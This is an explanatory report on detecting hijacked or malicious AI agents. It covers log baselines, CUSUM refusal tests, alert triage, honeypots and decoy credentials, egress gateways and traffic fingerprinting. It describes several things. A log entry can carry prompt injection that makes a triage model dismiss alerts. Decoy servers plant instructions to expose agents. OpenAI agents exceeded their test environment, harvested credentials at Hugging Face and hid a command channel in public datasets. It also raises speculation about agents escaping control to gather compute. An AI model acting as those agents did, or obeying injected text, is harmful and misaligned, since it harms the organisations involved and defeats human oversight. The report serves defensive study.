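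Request logs can also show a client reading other people's records. Most customers look at a handful of orders, all their own, so a client that requests orders 48213, 48214, 48215 and so on is probably working through the whole collection. The service can check for sequential numbers, but counting how many different owners' records the account has requested is more reliable because it works whatever order the requests come in. An accountant's agent may legitimately read thousands of invoices in an hour, but they should all belong to the accountant's clients.

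Refused requests are informative if the log records the reason. A string of "too many requests" responses may mean only that a developer set an agent's speed too high. Repeated wrong passwords suggest that someone is guessing, while "no permission" responses from many different functions suggest that someone is testing what they can access. Identical failures in quick succession are often software retrying a broken request.

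Changes to privileges include creating an API key, adding an administrator and changing the email address that receives password resets. Businesses make such changes every day, but a new key is more suspicious if the account has just had a burst of refusals, and even more so if the client then uses the key to repeat a refused request. OCSF 1.8.0 also includes objects for recording an account's unused privileges. Removing these privileges limits what a hijacked agent can do, and any attempt to use a removed privilege will appear in the log as a refusal.

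The hardest attacks to find consist entirely of permitted calls. An agent may have good reasons to export a customer list and permission to create public download links, but if it creates a link right after exporting the list, it may be publishing the list. A security team can write a rule for each dangerous combination it thinks of, but an API with 200 functions has 40,000 possible ordered pairs of calls, and most teams will miss some of the dangerous ones.

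### Comparing behaviour with a baseline

A service can also measure how far a client's activity departs from its baseline, without defining attacks in advance. Suppose an agent reads an average of 40 records an hour, with a standard deviation of 10. Reading 100 in an hour would be six standard deviations above the average, which is extremely unlikely if hourly counts follow a normal distribution. Real counts tend to have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, for instance at the end of the month, so teams usually set thresholds from past data.

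The same idea works for sequences. For each pair of calls, the service uses past sessions to estimate p, the share of times the second call follows the first, and gives that step a surprise score of −ln(p). A step that happens half the time scores 0.69, and one that happens once in a thousand times scores 6.9. The table uses invented figures for a shop.

| Sequence of calls | How often each step follows the one before | Average surprise per step |
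|---|---|---|
| Search, view product, add to basket, pay | 50%, 30%, 60% | 0.80 |
| Log in, export address book, create API key, change refund account | 1%, 0.2%, 0.5% | 5.37 |

The second sequence stands out even if the client had permission for every call. This simple version compares only neighbouring calls, so it can miss a dangerous pair separated by ordinary activity. A service can also check which calls occur together anywhere in the same session.

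Unusual behaviour is often harmless. A shop that launches a gift-card page will log thousands of new request sequences. An agent's operator may switch to a new model that solves the same task with different calls, which immediately makes the old baseline misleading. If the service keeps updating the baseline to allow for such changes, it will come to treat misuse that grows slowly enough as normal.

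Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect baselines to work less well against agents than against human attackers. People develop consistent habits that defenders can learn, whereas agents may vary their methods, stay below alarm thresholds, and use the same tools and APIs as the authorised agents around them. This is mostly a forecast based on what agents can do, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues do not measure how many attacks current systems miss for this reason.

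### A running test for refusals

A fixed limit, such as 20 refusals a day, is a poor way to detect a hijacked agent. A busy legitimate agent may exceed the limit, while a hijacked one may do its damage in only 50 requests without reaching it. A sequential test instead updates the evidence after every request and raises an alarm once the evidence is strong enough. One of the simplest is the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which statisticians developed to find faults in factory production.

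Suppose the service normally refuses 2% of an agent's requests and expects this to rise to 20% after a hijack. For each request, it calculates the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the outcome fits the hijacked rate than the normal one:

- For a refusal, the ratio is ln(0.20 / 0.02) = 2.30.
- For a success, the ratio is ln(0.80 / 0.98) = −0.20.

A refusal is ten times as likely after a hijack, so it counts heavily. A success is only slightly less likely, so it reduces the sum a little. The service adds the ratio to a running total that cannot fall below zero:

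```
S_t = max(0, S_(t-1) + log-likelihood ratio of request t)
```

The detector raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold, here 5. Without the floor at zero, a year of good behaviour would make S_t very negative, and a hijacked agent would trigger an alarm only after thousands of refusals.

The next table follows one agent after a hijack.

| Requests | Outcome | S at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0 |
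| 2 | Refusal | 2.30 |
| 3–5 | Three successes | 1.69 |
| 6 | Refusal | 4.00 |
| 7–10 | Four successes | 3.18 |
| 11 | Refusal | 5.49 (alarm) |

This agent had slightly more refusals than expected. At a refusal rate of exactly 20%, the sum rises by an average of 0.2 × 2.30 − 0.8 × 0.20, or about 0.30, per request, so it takes about 17 requests to reach 5. At the normal rate of 2%, the average change is −0.15, so the sum keeps returning to zero.

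With these settings, three refusals within 12 requests are always enough to reach the threshold. A normal agent can still reach it by chance, and would cause a false alarm about once every 2,600 requests. An API that handles a million requests a day from normal agents would therefore have nearly 400 false alarms a day. Doubling the threshold to 10 would make false alarms more than a hundred times rarer, but it would also double the average delay to about 34 requests.

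The calculation assumes that one refusal does not make another more likely. In practice, refusals tend to cluster because software retries failed requests, so false alarms would be more frequent than calculated unless the service counted identical retries only once.

Smaller increases in the refusal rate are much harder to detect. If a hijack raises the rate to 5% instead of 20%, the sum changes by an average of 0.05 × 2.30 − 0.95 × 0.20, or about −0.08, per request, so it drifts downwards, as it does at any rate below about 8%. It reaches 5 only when several refusals occur close together by chance, which takes more than 200 requests on average. An agent that needs 50 requests will usually have finished by then.

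The service could design the test for a rise to 5%, but the two rates are so similar that each request provides very little evidence. A refusal would add 0.92 and a success would subtract 0.03, and the sum would take about 300 requests to reach the same threshold. The service can run both tests at once, but no settings will let it detect a small change quickly without raising many false alarms. A hijacked agent that makes only permitted requests, such as submitting inflated insurance claims, may cause no extra refusals to count.

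### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service has 10 million sessions, of which 100 are harmful, and its detector catches 95% of the harmful sessions with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector will flag 95 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
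| Flagged | 95 | 10,000 | 10,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,989,900 | 9,989,905 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Of the 10,095 sessions the detector flags, 95 are harmful, a precision of about 0.9%. If the service blocked every flagged session, it would also block 10,000 harmless ones.

Even a detector that caught all 100 attacks would have a precision of just 1%, so lowering the false positive rate would help far more than catching more attacks. For half the alarms to be genuine, the service would have to reduce that rate to about one in 100,000. Few published tests are large enough to show that a detector can do this, and the tests of the fingerprint classifiers were far too small.

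A second check can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the service runs another test on the 10,095 flagged sessions that keeps 90% of the harmful ones and only 1% of the harmless ones. About 86 harmful and 100 harmless sessions remain, and precision rises to 46%. Two tests based on the same evidence would do much worse, because the second would often flag the same harmless sessions as the first. A refusal count and a check on record ownership are therefore a better pair than two refusal counts.

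The right threshold also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A service may be able to tolerate 10,000 false alarms if each one only triggers a request for confirmation before a payment, but probably not if each one suspends an account.

### More alerts than analysts can read

Alerts that need judgement go to analysts, who usually work in a security operations centre (SOC). They sort the alerts (triage), then investigate those that look serious. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that SOCs receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and that 67% go unreviewed. They cite an academic survey of alert fatigue, but the numbers apparently come from Vectra AI's *2023 State of Threat Detection*.

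Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection software, commissioned the research. Sapio Research surveyed 2,000 analysts at organisations with more than 1,000 employees in March and April 2023, so the figures are analysts' own reports rather than counts from alert systems. The report's summary describes 67% of alerts as "ignored", while the main text says analysts are "unable to deal with" them. Vectra argues that existing tools create too much noise and that buyers should demand better ones, which is also its sales pitch. The survey is good evidence that analysts feel overloaded, but weaker evidence for a figure as exact as 4,484. It also predates most of today's agents.

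The analysts said that 83% of their alerts were false positives, which would mean a precision of about 17%. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite another study in which the share reached 99% in some workplaces. Both figures are shares of alerts, whereas the false positive rate, as used here, is a share of harmless cases. Even with a false positive rate of 0.1%, 99% of a detector's alerts can easily be false, as the example of 10 million sessions shows.

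If those sessions were one day's traffic, the detector's 10,095 alerts would be more than twice the 4,484 that Vectra AI's average centre receives from all its tools. A team that could handle a third of 4,484 alerts, or about 1,480, would reach only about 14 of the 95 harmful sessions if it chose alerts at random. Many teams rank alerts by strength of evidence, which should improve on this, but they would then miss the attacks that rank too low to be reviewed.

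Agents could make the overload worse. Attackers may use them to run more attacks that need careful investigation, and agents doing legitimate work may set off alarms that engineers designed for traffic from human customers or fixed scripts.

### What AI-assisted triage has achieved

Older automation follows fixed rules, such as blocking any address on a list. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that language models could do some of the work that needs judgement, such as gathering related entries, explaining an unfamiliar sequence and recommending which alerts to close. Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several start-ups already sell tools for this.

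The best-known evidence comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), which found that analysts completed investigations 45–61% faster with AI assistance. The study compared analysts working with and without a product from Dropzone AI. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, announced it as a joint report with Dropzone AI (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025), so the company whose product was tested had a part in the study. The announcement does not make clear who paid for it.

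Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) describes how researchers randomly assigned 148 security staff to use either Dropzone AI or conventional tools from Amazon and Microsoft. Each person investigated two simulated alerts, one about unauthorised access to stored files and one about failed logins that suggested someone was trying stolen passwords. The Dropzone AI group was 45% faster on the first and 61% faster on the second. The completeness of its reports fell by 16% between the two tasks, compared with 29% for the other group.

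Random assignment makes it likely that the product caused the difference in speed. The accuracy results are less clear. Virtualization Review reports 97% accuracy with AI and 86% without it on the first task, and 85% and 81% on the second. These are improvements of 11 and 4 percentage points, or about 13% and 5% in relative terms. The Cloud Security Alliance claims 22–29% higher accuracy in its own summary, which matches neither calculation.

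The study also tested only alerts that other staff had already escalated and that needed a person to confirm a malicious finding. When fewer than 1% of flagged sessions are real attacks, reviewers mostly have to dismiss harmless sessions without also dismissing the few attacks. Two simulated alerts are too few to measure how often an assistant would get this wrong.

Even if the gain in speed carried over to everyday triage, it might not be enough. With 45–61% less time per alert, the team that handles 1,480 alerts a day could handle about 2,700 to 3,800, still short of 4,484. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also cite experimental AI agents that roughly halved the number of alerts needing human review in certain settings. In the example above, that would leave about 5,000 false alarms and a precision just under 2%, assuming the agents discarded no real attacks. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge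 that there are still few independent evaluations in working security centres.

Automated triage can also miss attacks without anyone noticing. If a company judges the system by how many alerts it closes, it may close too many. A model may wrongly describe an attack as harmless, and analysts who trust the description will stop looking. The model's explanation is also generated text, and may not reflect how it reached its verdict. Having people review a random sample of closed alerts is a sensible precaution, since otherwise the company won't know how many attacks the system dismissed.

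### Instructions hidden in the logs

Request logs contain text that clients choose, including search terms, file names, header values and the parameters of tool calls. Conventional programs store this text without acting on it, but a language model reviewing the logs processes it together with its instructions and does not always distinguish the two. An attacker could therefore put text in a request to make the model classify the session as an authorised test, for example. Mittelsteadt and colleagues list this kind of prompt injection among the risks of AI-assisted triage, and warn that the tools connected to a model may add further weaknesses.

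The consequences of a manipulated log entry depend on what the model can do. If the model only drafts summaries for an analyst, the entry may waste the analyst's time or lead them to the wrong conclusion. If it can close alerts, one entry could hide a whole attack. A model that can also change firewall rules or search other systems might give the attacker more access than the original request did.

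A service can reduce the risk by withholding text that the model does not need. Counts of refusals, record owners and status codes are usually enough for a first decision, and they give clients little room to insert instructions. The service can also prevent the model from closing high-scoring alerts on its own, so that a client's text cannot persuade it to dismiss an alert raised by a cumulative sum or an ownership check. However, the free text sometimes contains the best evidence of an attack, so a person or a model still has to read it.

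Teams can test a triage tool by giving it the same harmful session with and without misleading text and comparing the verdicts. AMTSO's draft recommends repeating tests whose results vary and reporting the full range of outcomes, because a model may respond differently to identical input. For example, a tool may ignore a hidden instruction in one test and follow it in the next.

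## Decoy systems and test prompts that reveal agents

Request logs are hard to interpret because customers and attackers use the same functions. A decoy is a fake system, file or credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. The shop with the orders API could add a fake order, number 48216, that belongs to no customer. An agent working through the order numbers will soon request it, which an agent that reads only its own customer's orders will never do.

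Decoys raise few false alarms because few harmless sessions touch them. Suppose again that a service has 10 million sessions, 100 of them harmful. If 40 of the harmful sessions and 10 of the harmless ones touch a decoy, precision is 80%, compared with 0.9% for the detector in the earlier example. But the decoys miss the other 60 harmful sessions. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect near-zero false positives from decoys, but do not consider them reliable on their own because they can miss attacks.

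Harmless activity can still trigger a decoy, such as when a customer mistypes an order number or a company's backup software opens every file on a server. A decoy on the open internet also gets constant visits from bots that scan every address, so a visit there reveals little about who is attacking or how.

### Fake credentials, imitation services and full systems

The cheapest decoys are fake credentials and files, often called canary tokens or honeytokens. Decoy systems, or honeypots, range from shallow imitations of a service to complete computers that an attacker can break into. Mittelsteadt and colleagues estimated the costs below from one or two examples of each type.

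| Type | Usual placement | What it records | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake credential or file | Among real files, keys and database entries | Which item someone used, when, and from what IP address | $50 to set up, $1,200 a year |
| Shallow imitation of a service | Inside a company's network or on the open internet | Login attempts and the few commands it supports | $300–2,200 to set up, $4,000–14,000 a year |
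| Full working system | On the open internet, isolated from real systems | Every command, uploaded file and later step of the attack | $67,000–115,000 to set up, $61,000–120,000 a year |

Fake credentials are hard to recognise because an attacker can only test one by using it, which raises the alarm. At Grafana Labs, a software company, an attacker exploited a flaw in an automated workflow and tested some stolen Amazon cloud keys. One was a decoy, and testing it alerted the company immediately.

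A decoy that imitates a system only superficially soon runs out of convincing responses. A full system used as a decoy can keep an attacker busy much longer, but the attacker can use it to reach real systems if its owner does not isolate it properly.

None of these decoys automatically distinguishes an AI agent from a person or a script. For that, the defender needs a further test.

### Palisade's SSH experiment

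*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a test that Palisade Research built into an imitation SSH server. SSH is a protocol for logging in to a remote computer and running commands on it. The researchers wrote instructions to language models into the login message, the output of common commands and some files. In one, they told the model to run a made-up command, `cat8193`, before continuing with its task.

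A script ignores such text, but a language model may act on it. The defender is using prompt injection here. If the visitor ran the command, the server also prompted it to reveal its original instructions.

A curious person might also run the command, so Palisade measured how fast each visitor replied. Its own test agents, which ran on GPT-4o, typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. A fast reply therefore helps to rule out people. Most ordinary bots also replied that quickly, but obeying the text helps to rule them out. Palisade called a visitor a potential agent if it obeyed the text, and a confirmed agent if it also replied quickly.

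In one session, the visitor obeyed with a median reply time of 1.7 seconds. In another, the visitor also obeyed but often took more than 10 seconds between commands, and the researchers thought it was probably a person. The threshold may exclude some agents, since the web agents in the fingerprinting studies often paused longer than 1.7 seconds.

The researchers ran the server on ten IP addresses in several countries. To attract attackers, they gave it domain names that suggested government defence systems and had it listed in search engines for internet-connected devices.

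The first row of the table comes from Reworr and Volkov, the second from Dropzone AI, the third from Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard, and the last from Mittelsteadt and colleagues. All counts are cumulative.

| Data up to | Connection attempts | Potential agents | Confirmed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, after about three months | 8,130,731 | 8 | Not given |
| Mid-2025 | 12.4 million | 9 | 3 |
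| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |
| Early 2026 | Over 21 million | 14 | 3 |

### What so low a count can show

The 14 potential agents were detected among 21 million attempts, and the share of attackers that were agents can't be calculated from these figures because one attacker can connect many times. A single address had made 156,368 attempts by December 2025. The 14 detections came from only seven addresses, and three of those addresses accounted for ten detections.

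The experiment also counted only agents that obeyed the planted text. If one agent in 100 did so, the 14 detections would imply about 1,400 visits by agents, which is still less than 0.01% of the attempts. The count is therefore fairly good evidence that agents which read and sometimes obey such text were rare in this traffic. It is no evidence about agents that always ignore the text or never see it, which might happen if a model writes an attack script and the script makes the connections.

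The traffic also did not represent the most serious attacks. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that most of it was probably opportunistic scanning of low-value targets. A group with a capable agent might instead use it against a chosen bank or hospital, and Palisade's server would not record that attack.

Newer models are less likely to obey planted instructions. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports that such instructions are generally unreliable against frontier models such as Claude Opus 5, and warns that an obvious one reveals the trap to the agent. The number of potential agents detected did not rise between December 2025 and early 2026, but it is unclear from the experiment whether few agents visited or newer ones ignored the text.

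A shop could put test prompts on its real product pages, but the results would be harder to interpret. A visitor that obeys the text is probably a model, but it may be working for an honest customer. Visually hidden text could also confuse people who use screen readers. The test would be most likely to flag agents that are easy to manipulate, which may not be the ones trying to do harm.

### Fake AI services

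Some decoys in 2026 imitated AI services left open to the internet and revealed far more about attacking agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes one that received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses before the security company Symantec published its findings in October.

One visitor was an attack agent looking for other people's models to use without paying. An agent has to send its instructions to whatever model it uses, so when this one tried to use the decoy, Symantec received its full instruction set without needing a prompt injection. The instructions described about 74 tools, for tasks such as stealing credentials and installing software to mine cryptocurrency, and allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval.

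The 127,000 figure counts requests, not agents. Symantec did not report how many attackers were behind the requests or how many victims the agent had compromised, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*.

Two other projects found similar activity. *Proof Over Prediction*, from the security company Zenity, reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on the company's AI decoys and describes attackers using exposed AI services to run agents against third parties. *OllamaDrama* (2026), an academic study, recorded attempts to exploit its own imitation of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Together with Symantec's case, these results show that attackers use agents outside the laboratory, but not what share of attacks involve one.

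### Traps that do not rely on hidden instructions

Pasquini and colleagues designed decoys that make an agent reveal itself while pursuing its own goal. In one, the agent finds a service that appears to hold passwords for a company's systems. Before releasing them, the service prompts the agent to name its model and write a short record of the change it is making, as a real company's system might.

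Across three decoys, agents gave their model's true name at some point in 89% of runs, though they gave at least one false name in 32% of runs. If an agent gave no believable name, the researchers compared its writing with samples from known models. Using both names and writing comparisons, they identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time.

How an agent handles a decoy's responses can reveal which framework it runs on. Some frameworks hide part of a password before showing it to the model, so the agent later tries to log in with the shortened version. Frameworks also differ in how long they wait for a slow reply. With four candidate frameworks, these signs identified the right one in 92% of runs.

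When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the names no longer helped identify them, but their writing still did. As with other fingerprints, these scores require samples from the candidates.

Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) also used decoys to trigger a defence in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*. They added fake pages and credentials to vulnerable web applications. Once a client touched a decoy, or attacked a part of the application that the defence had marked as risky, a router sent all of that client's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

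In a test on 40 web vulnerabilities, Claude Opus 4.8 compromised 26 of the real applications without the defence and 5 with it. ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions, compromised 20 without the defence and none with it, although only 31 of the defended runs were valid. On 20 new vulnerabilities, ARTEX's successes fell from 15 to none. In about half of ARTEX's defended runs, the defence diverted the attack to the decoy copy, where it still succeeded.

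The results do not separate the effect of the decoys from that of the rule about risky parts. Each client was also easy to recognise in the test because every attacker connected through its own channel. On a public site, an attacker that changed its session or address could start again as a new visitor. An attack that succeeds before the client touches a decoy still reaches the real application.

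### Decoys for an organisation's own agents

Decoys can catch an organisation's own agents when they go beyond their scope. A company that uses an agent to review code might place a fake payroll password where the review would never need to look. Any use of that password would show that something was wrong. An attacker might have hijacked the agent, an employee might have changed its instructions, or the agent might have exceeded its task.

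Decoy placement has to account for agents' normal behavior. An agent searching for a configuration setting may legitimately open every file in a folder, including a decoy. Using a fake password is therefore stronger evidence of harmful activity than reading the file that contains it.

A test by Tracebit, which sells decoys, suggests that agents exploring a company's systems find the decoys placed there. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) describes 152 runs in which agents running on five models attacked an imitation of a company's Amazon cloud account. Some runs had no decoy, and some had a fake secret, which raised an alert in every run that included it.

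Tracebit's fake secret also contained text intended to trigger the model's safety training and make it stop. Agents completed at least one attack path in 91% of the runs without the decoy and 15% of those with it. The company has not tested models with their safety training removed, so an attacker might avoid this effect by using one. The alert does not depend on the model refusing.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* discusses an intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Over a weekend in July 2026, AI agents collected credentials and moved between Hugging Face's internal systems. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. A fake credential planted among the real ones might have given an early warning. OpenAI could also have placed decoys in its test environment, but these would not have detected what the agents did after leaving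 it.

Few organisations have treated decoys as essential. In *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, Zeltser writes that he has not seen major security frameworks, contracts or insurance policies require them, and that security teams already have more urgent work. He suggests adding decoys to projects that already have the teams' attention, including those that deploy AI agents.

### Decoys near computing resources

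Mittelsteadt and colleagues also propose decoys to look for agents that operate outside human control. Such an agent would need computing power to keep running, and money or stolen accounts to get it, so defenders could place decoys near clusters of AI chips, stores of cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. AI companies could also create fake files of model weights (the data needed to run a copy of the model elsewhere) and raise an alarm if an agent tried to read or move them.

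The proposal requires defenders to know only what such an agent would need, not what it would look like. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that the threat is speculative. They also call it an unsolved problem to distinguish an agent outside human control from a highly autonomous one that still has an operator.

An alarm from a decoy near computing resources would be good evidence of attempted theft, but weak evidence that an agent had escaped control. The agent Symantec captured searched for leaked keys and computing power, and Symantec concluded that it was designed to sustain itself. But criminals had built it and instructed it to do these things.

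### Will capable agents recognise decoys?

The best-known evidence that skilled attackers fall for decoys comes from human attackers. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) studied red-teamers, professionals hired to test organisations' systems by attacking them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that all 120 participants who explored a network containing decoys interacted with them, even when the researchers had warned them about the decoys, and that 52% of the attackers' commands targeted decoys.

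The figure of 120 is hard to reconcile with the study's design. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues counted 138 participants in total, and *The Tularosa study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, reports that the researchers varied whether decoys were present. Mittelsteadt and colleagues themselves report that only one person in a group of about 60 correctly identified a decoy. The main result does not depend on the exact number, but it applies to people working through a test network in a limited time.

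Agents might do better or worse than the participants in the human study. They can check every system for signs of a decoy without getting tired, and once a developer adds such checks to a popular framework, everyone who uses the framework has them. Warned participants in the study also worked more slowly and made less progress, but this effect may depend on human doubt and caution.

However, current models often fall for obvious decoys. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports research by Horizon3, a security company, in which 21 models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) also gives a figure of about 37% for humans. That rate is consistent with the study in which everyone touched a decoy. If a person falls for each decoy 37% of the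 time and meets ten of them, the chance of falling for at least one is about 99%, assuming the choices are independent.

Horizon3's result may reflect how agents behave by default more than what they can do. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attack agent identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt described what to look for, and 19% of the time without that help. Custom-built decoys should be harder to recognise because they lack the known signs of popular products. *Honeyval* (2026) offers a way to test this by letting attacking agents report a suspected decoy and leave, as a cautious real attacker might.

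An agent that recognises one decoy can still be fooled by another. Roh and colleagues told the attacking agents to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, but ARTEX still reported a fake secret as genuine in 30 of its 120 planned runs with decoys. In five of those 30 runs, its report correctly labelled another item as a decoy.

### What decoys miss, and false evidence

Decoys cannot detect an attack that never touches them. An agent that submits inflated insurance claims through the normal API does not need to explore the insurer's network, and a flood of traffic aimed at a website can bypass every decoy. If an attacker uses a model only to write malware offline, a decoy may later record the malware but not the model's part in creating it.

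An attacker that recognises a decoy can also use it to plant false evidence. It might imitate another group's methods, slow its replies to look human, or send a flood of requests to distract defenders from a real attack. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a case in which attackers fed the domain names of legitimate security companies into research decoys, and other organisations then blocked those companies. Contact with a decoy is strong evidence that something is wrong, but defenders need to check the names and addresses an attacker leaves there before blocking them or sharing them as indicators.

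## Monitoring outgoing traffic where agents and AI-driven malware run

An organisation that runs AI agents can also look for harmful activity in the traffic leaving its own network. Unlike the operator of the receiving service, it knows what each agent is supposed to be doing. If a hospital tells an agent to submit an insurance claim and the agent contacts a file-sharing site, the hospital can tell that this is unexpected, whereas the site's operator sees only another visitor. The same monitoring can reveal malware on an infected computer, including a newer kind that queries a language model while it runs.

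### Sending an agent's traffic through a gateway

Operators usually send every outgoing connection through a server called a gateway, and a firewall blocks the agent from connecting any other way. The gateway allows connections only to destinations on a list the operator provides.

The claims agent at Tokenridge General, the invented hospital, needs to reach only the hospital's records system, the insurer's API and the model provider. The hospital could monitor it as follows:

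1. The hospital's software starts a task and issues the agent a credential that works only for that task.
2. When the agent calls a tool, the software records the call and the task number.
3. The agent's computer looks up the insurer's IP address through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. The hospital runs the DNS server that answers, and records the lookup.
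4. The agent presents its credential to the gateway and asks for a connection. The gateway checks the destination against the list and allows or refuses it. It records the task, the time and the amount of data sent in each direction.

The hospital can then match each connection to a tool call and a task. The table shows an invented extract from the combined records.

| Time | Task | Tool call | Destination | Sent | Decision |
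|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Claim 5531 | Submit claim | `api.llmutual.example` | 48 KB | Allowed |
| 09:14:09 | Claim 5531 | None | `files.example` | 0 | Refused |
| 09:14:31 | Claim 5531 | Submit claim | `api.llmutual.example` | 310 MB | Allowed |

The first connection is normal. The second doesn't match any tool call, so the agent may have run code of its own, or other software on the computer may have tried to connect. The third went to a permitted destination after a permitted tool call, but the agent sent over 6,000 times as much data as in the first.

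Short lists of allowed destinations suit agents with narrow jobs, but a shopping assistant may need to visit any shop on the web, and a coding agent has to download software packages from public collections. OpenAI describes a compromise in its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident. Agents in its research environment ran in isolated containers and got packages from an internal service, Artifactory, instead of contacting the public collections. Some could also read web pages through WebCache, a service with centrally enforced controls. OpenAI varied the strictness of the rules according to the work.

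With this design, Artifactory and WebCache make connections on the agent's behalf, so the operator has to restrict and monitor those services as carefully as the agent itself.

Destination lists are also imprecise for sites that host material from millions of people. An agent with permission to download datasets from Hugging Face can download an attacker's dataset too. A gateway could allow downloads and refuse uploads only if it can read the requests, not just the site's name.

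Elastic, a security software company, advises customers to watch for a program's first connection to an unusual domain, contact with file-sharing services, and programs that encode or split up data just before sending it. A list of known malicious addresses would have been of limited use at Hugging Face, because the agents kept moving their control channel between ordinary public services.

### What encryption hides

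A gateway that forwards encrypted traffic without decrypting it can collect little more information than an internet provider could. It can record the timing, volume and direction of the data, and usually the destination's name, from the DNS lookup or the Client Hello.

The operator can see more by having the gateway decrypt the traffic. The operator installs its own certificate on the agents' computers, and the gateway then holds one encrypted connection with the agent and another with the destination. This lets the gateway distinguish uploads from downloads and check their contents. But the gateway also handles any passwords and medical records in that traffic in readable form, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. Some software accepts only the destination's own certificate and will refuse to connect through the gateway.

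Timing can expose suspicious traffic even when its destination looks ordinary. At Hugging Face, the agents installed a script on servers that processed datasets. According to OpenAI, the script fetched its next commands from a public dataset on Hugging Face, where those servers would be expected to connect. But it checked every five seconds, and few ordinary jobs fetch one small file so regularly. Monitoring software does, so an analyst would still have to identify the program responsible.

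Traffic volume may become a less useful sign of data theft. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect that agents could analyse stolen data inside the victim's network and send out only the valuable parts. They also cite the security company Palo Alto Networks' finding that the fastest 25% of attacks in 2025 extracted data four times as quickly as a year earlier. A team that reviews traffic volumes once a day may find the theft only after it is complete.

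### Identifying agents from encrypted traffic

In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how much traffic timing and volume alone reveal about agents. They examined the connection between a user and an agent hosted elsewhere, which an employer or internet provider could observe. They did not examine the requests the agent then sends to websites.

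An agent's traffic pattern depends on its task. An agent generating an image sends a short text description, pauses, and then delivers a large burst of data. A web search produces one burst for the search and another for the summary. A conversation without tools produces a fairly even flow.

To gather examples, the researchers asked each agent to suggest queries suited to its abilities, then refined these using its documentation. The queries had to suit the agent because an agent for writing emails, for example, may answer a casual question about health without using its special functions, leaving no distinctive pattern. They recorded the encrypted traffic, divided it into short slices of equal length, and counted the packets and bytes in each slice. A neural network learned to recognise agents from these counts.

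The neural network classified activity into five types with an F1 of 0.924 and identified the agent from among 50 with an F1 of 0.866. When the researchers added agents that were absent from the training data, the median F1 stayed above 0.80. This is a more realistic test than the fixed lists used for many of the browser fingerprinting scores. But the researchers chose queries that would bring out each agent's distinctive functions, so ordinary use would probably be harder to classify.

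A company could use this method to detect staff use of unapproved agents without decrypting any traffic. It would learn much less about whether those agents were doing harm. An agent that writes code is likely to produce similar traffic whether the code fixes a flaw or exploits one.

The researchers' main concern was that the method also reveals a good deal about the people using the agents. They tried to guess each person's occupation, from 12 broad categories, based on which agents the person used. For simulated users in the 551 occupations most exposed to language models, the right category was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Across all 923 occupations in the dataset, this top-three accuracy fell to 58.9%. For 49 real people with experience of agents, it was 69.1%, based on their usage preferences.

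Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated use of a diagnostic agent could reveal a medical condition in the same way. An operator that monitors its own agents in a data centre learns little about anyone's private life, but the same analysis applied to employees' laptops may reveal things about them that the operator has no reason to know.

### Malware that consults a model

Most malware either contains the commands it will run or receives them from a server the attacker controls. LAMEHUG, which Ukraine's computer emergency response team documented in June 2025, queried a language model for commands while running. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that Russian state-sponsored attackers used LAMEHUG against Ukrainian targets.

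Malware that gets its commands from an AI model as it runs is harder to recognise from its file, because the file doesn't contain the commands. But the malware has to contact the model, and if a provider hosts that model, the network's records will show a DNS lookup and a connection.

How strongly that connection suggests an infection depends on the computer. A company might have 1,000 developers' laptops, 900 of which contact a model provider every day, and 500 payroll servers that have no reason to. If one of those 900 laptops is infected, flagging every laptop that contacts a model provider will produce 900 alerts, only one of them correct, for a precision of about 0.1%. If one payroll server is infected and a technician is testing a new AI tool on another, the same rule applied to the servers will produce two alerts, one of them correct, for a precision of 50%.

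Elastic sells a rule that detects connections to common model providers, but recommends it for establishing what is normal, not for identifying malicious traffic. An analyst can also check which program opened the connection. On a developer's laptop, a browser or an approved coding tool is a likely source, but a program that appeared a minute earlier is worth investigating. Elastic also has a rule for DNS lookups by recently created programs.

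Outgoing calls to a model are becoming a weaker sign of malware as more ordinary software makes them in the background. Malware can also avoid leaving this sign by running a model locally or blending in with traffic that the network already permits.

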